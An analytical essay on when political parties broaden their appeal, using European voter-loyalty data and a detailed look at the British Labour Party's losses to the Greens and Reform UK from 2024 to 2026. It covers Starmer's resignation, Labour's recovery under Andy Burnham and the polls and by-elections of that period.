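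### When do parties risk a broader appeal?

Parties seem to consider how loyal their voters are before they look for new ones. The evidence covers 282 parties in 31 European countries and comes from surveys between 1996 and 2021 in which people rated each party from 0 to 10. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a voter's loyalty is the square of her rating for her own party minus the square of her rating for another. Her loyalty is 0.17 if she rates them 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.80 if she rates them 0.9 and 0.1. A party's opportunity to win new voters depends on how much it appeals to people who voted for another party.

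The other half of the data is the share of each manifesto that deals with the party's core issues, such as the environment for Greens or the welfare state for social democrats. This share averages 24%, with 19% for parties in government and almost 26% for those in opposition.

Parties wrote more about subjects outside their core issues when they had a good chance of attracting new voters and their existing voters were loyal. When loyalty was low, they kept closer to their core issues even if new voters were available. Parties with loyal voters but little chance of winning others also concentrated more on their core issues.

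These are patterns in what parties chose to write about, so they do not show that parties changed their positions or that the strategy worked. The causation could also be reversed, because a party that broadens its appeal will attract voters who are less attached to it. Still, the ratings are a better guide than turnout records to whether a party can move safely, because they show whether a voter likes a second party nearly as much. However, they measure loyalty only to the party as it is now.

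### Labour's broad but shallow victory

The British Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024 with about a third of the vote, but its polling lead soon disappeared. LabourList's *Labour losing more votes to Greens and Lib Dems than Reform* (2025) reported a January 2025 survey in which only 54% of Labour's 2024 voters said they would still vote for it. Labour was losing votes to the Greens and the centrist Liberal Democrats on one side, and to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's radical right party, on the other.

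Labour has lost seats because voters left it for both the Greens and Reform. In February 2026 the Greens won a by-election in Gorton and Denton, in Greater Manchester, with 41% of the vote. Reform had 29%, and Labour's share fell by 25 points to 25%. After the local elections that May, the polling expert John Curtice wrote that Labour's vote had tended to fall more where the Greens did well than where Reform did. According to GB News' *Labour lost more voters to Greens than Reform UK at local elections* (2026), he thought that votes moving from Labour to the Greens had sometimes let Reform take a Labour seat.

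Elsewhere, defections to the Greens explain little of Labour's losses. On Gateshead council, in north-east England, Reform won 37% of the vote and went from no seats to 38 of the 66. Labour's vote share fell by 22 points and the Greens' rose by only 4, so even if every new Green voter had come from Labour, they would account for less than a fifth of its losses.

Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister soon after those elections. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, had just won a seat in parliament by easily beating Reform, and he replaced Starmer in July (*After decade of chaos, UK's ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham*, The Irish Times, 2026).

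### Who left Labour, and who might return?

At the end of Starmer's premiership, YouGov (2026) found that only 41% of Labour's 2024 voters still planned to vote for it. It also asked those who had left whether they would consider coming back. Multiplying the share who had left by the share of them who would consider returning gives a rough estimate of the share of its 2024 voters Labour could recover.

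| Where Labour's 2024 voters had gone | Per 100 Labour voters | Share who would consider returning | Recoverable voters per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 17 | 51% | 8.7 |
| Undecided | 12 | 42% | 5.0 |
| Liberal Democrats | 9 | 56% | 5.0 |
| Conservatives | 4 | 27% | 1.1 |
| Reform UK | 6 | 11% | 0.7 |

Being willing to consider a party is very different from voting for it. But the gap between voters Labour lost to Reform and those it lost to the Greens is so wide that the two-for-one rule hardly matters. In a contest between Labour and Reform, voters returning from Reform would add less than 2 per 100 to Labour's margin, even though each counts twice, compared with almost 9 from the Greens.

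Labour might instead win over Reform supporters who did not vote for it in 2024. Nuffield College research from September 2025 suggests that this would be hard, since few Reform supporters have voted Labour this century. Green and Miori, who work there, also show that most people who switch parties stay within a left or a right bloc. Some of those who did cross from Labour to the right were returning to it. YouGov found that 47% of Labour voters who had gone to the Conservatives, and 34% of those who had gone to Reform, had voted Conservative in 2019.

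Pollsters disagree about how many of Labour's 2024 voters went left and how many went right, so Labour could have justified opposite strategies depending on which poll it trusted. In July 2026, More in Common (2026) estimated that 16% had gone to parties of the right and 14% to parties of the left, while YouGov estimated 10% to the Conservatives and Reform and 26% to the Greens and Liberal Democrats. More in Common also found that Labour was keeping about three fifths of its 2024 voters, though some of those who left had already begun to return. In an earlier More in Common analysis, two in five of those who had switched to another party chose Reform.

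First-past-the-post gives Labour some leverage over the voters it has lost to the left. Among those who had switched to the Greens, 37% thought Labour had the better chance of winning where they lived and 22% thought the Greens did, so a warning about Reform might bring some of them back. Among those who had switched to the Liberal Democrats, 45% thought their new party had the better chance and 21% thought Labour did. Some of them were probably voting tactically against the right, which loses Labour votes but not necessarily seats.

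### Was it the platform or the record in office?

A governing party can lose voters without moving its platform if people dislike what happens while it is in power. In the sixteen-country study, main left parties in government lost past voters when economic growth was low, but strong growth did little to keep them.

Many of Labour's lost voters gave reasons of this kind. YouGov found that 31% of them named the cost of living as a main reason for leaving, and it mattered in every group. Broken promises, a lack of direction and Starmer himself were each cited by 26%. Labour's platform mattered more to the voters who went left. Among those who switched to the Greens, 44% said Labour had been too right-wing, whereas only 13% of those who switched to Reform said it had been too left-wing or liberal. So of every 100 people who had voted Labour, between 7 and 8 had gone to the Greens and said Labour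 was too right-wing, while fewer than one had gone to Reform and said it was too left-wing or liberal. The main grievance among those who chose Reform was immigration, which 61% said was still too high. They could have been judging Labour's position or its results.

People do not always know why they changed their minds, so it helps to survey the same people repeatedly. *Economic security as Labour's electoral foundation*, by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, and researchers at Nuffield College, uses surveys from March 2024, October 2024 and April 2025. Each had about 8,000 respondents, and about 4,500 people answered all three. The table shows how much more likely Labour voters were to stop supporting the party when their circumstances or opinions changed.

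| Change in the voter | To Reform | To the Liberal Democrats | To undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became worried about her family's finances | +5.5 points | +3.4 points | +4.2 points |
| Turned against further immigration | +4.1 points | No effect | No effect |

On this evidence, a stricter line on immigration could reduce only Labour's losses to Reform, and it might increase its losses to the left. Labour lost votes to both over financial worries, so improving people's finances would avoid this trade-off.

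The study is better at explaining which voters left Labour than why so many did. Average worry about family finances hardly changed, at 5.4 out of 10 in all three surveys, so rising insecurity cannot account for a large fall in Labour's support. A better explanation is that people who were already worried began to blame Labour for their insecurity once the party was in government. The study finds that insecure voters were more likely than others to leave if they thought Labour was managing the economy badly.

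It is also hard to say how far Labour had moved to the centre. Cooper (2026), in *Who is Andy Burnham For?*, writes that Starmer's government pursued progressive economic policies but often used language meant for voters on the right, which alienated progressives and did not convince those voters. Prentice (2026), in *How Labour Lost Its Voter Coalition and the 2026 Local Elections*, likewise blames the pursuit of Reform voters for breaking up Labour's coalition. Both write for Labour-aligned groups that want the party to change course. If Cooper is right, Labour's record is weak evidence about centrist economic policy, but it does illustrate how a party can lose supporters by making a move that its intended audience doesn't believe.

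### What changed under Burnham

Labour recovered quickly after it changed leader. Its support rose from 19% in June to 27% in September, according to Survation's *Two months of Burnham* (2026), while Reform and the Greens were both well below their peaks from earlier in the year. Hylander (2026) reports in *Did Labour voters ever really leave?* that Labour was keeping 54% of its 2024 voters in March and 68% in September. The share of them planning to vote Green fell from 18% in April to 10%.

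Living costs cannot have changed enough in two months to explain this, but voters' view of the party did change. In June, the share of people who thought Labour was divided was 49 points higher than the share who thought it was united. By August the gap was 12 points. Voters were also much more likely to think Labour knew what it stood for. Before the handover, YouGov had found that people who had left Labour for the Greens rated Burnham 76 points higher than Starmer, although they still preferred the Green leader, Zack Polanski.

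New leaders often do well for a few months, and The Irish Times (2026) attributes part of Reform's decline to a series of donation scandals. It is therefore impossible to say how much of Labour's recovery came from its platform, its leader or its opponents' mistakes.

Hylander asks whether the voters who turned to the Greens had really left Labour or were trying to make it listen. In Hirschman's terms, the second would make their exit a form of voice. After Labour's defeat in Gorton and Denton, Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the party, urged the government not to "shift left". He called the Green vote a "temporary coalition" that included protest voters, according to City AM's *Greens close gap with Labour in polls after historic by-election win*. Watson seems to have been right that much of it was temporary, but many of those voters came back only after Labour had replaced its leader,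 so their return does not show that Labour could safely have ignored them.

Polanski stood in the October by-election in Holborn and St Pancras, Starmer's old London seat. Labour beat him by 45% to 33%, according to BriefTea's *Labour Wins Holborn and St Pancras By-Election*, with a 13-point swing to the Greens since 2024. Swing is half the change in the margin, so Labour's lead over the Greens had fallen from about 38 points to 12. PoliticsHome's *Labour Believe They Can Win Back Green Voters* (2026) reported that Labour figures were encouraged but wary of drawing national conclusions from one seat.

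YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) put Labour first with 25%, ten points below its share at the 2024 election. The Conservatives and Reform had 22% each. Labour could lead with a quarter of the vote because the right was split almost evenly between those two parties, and if either collapsed, its voters would probably go to the other.
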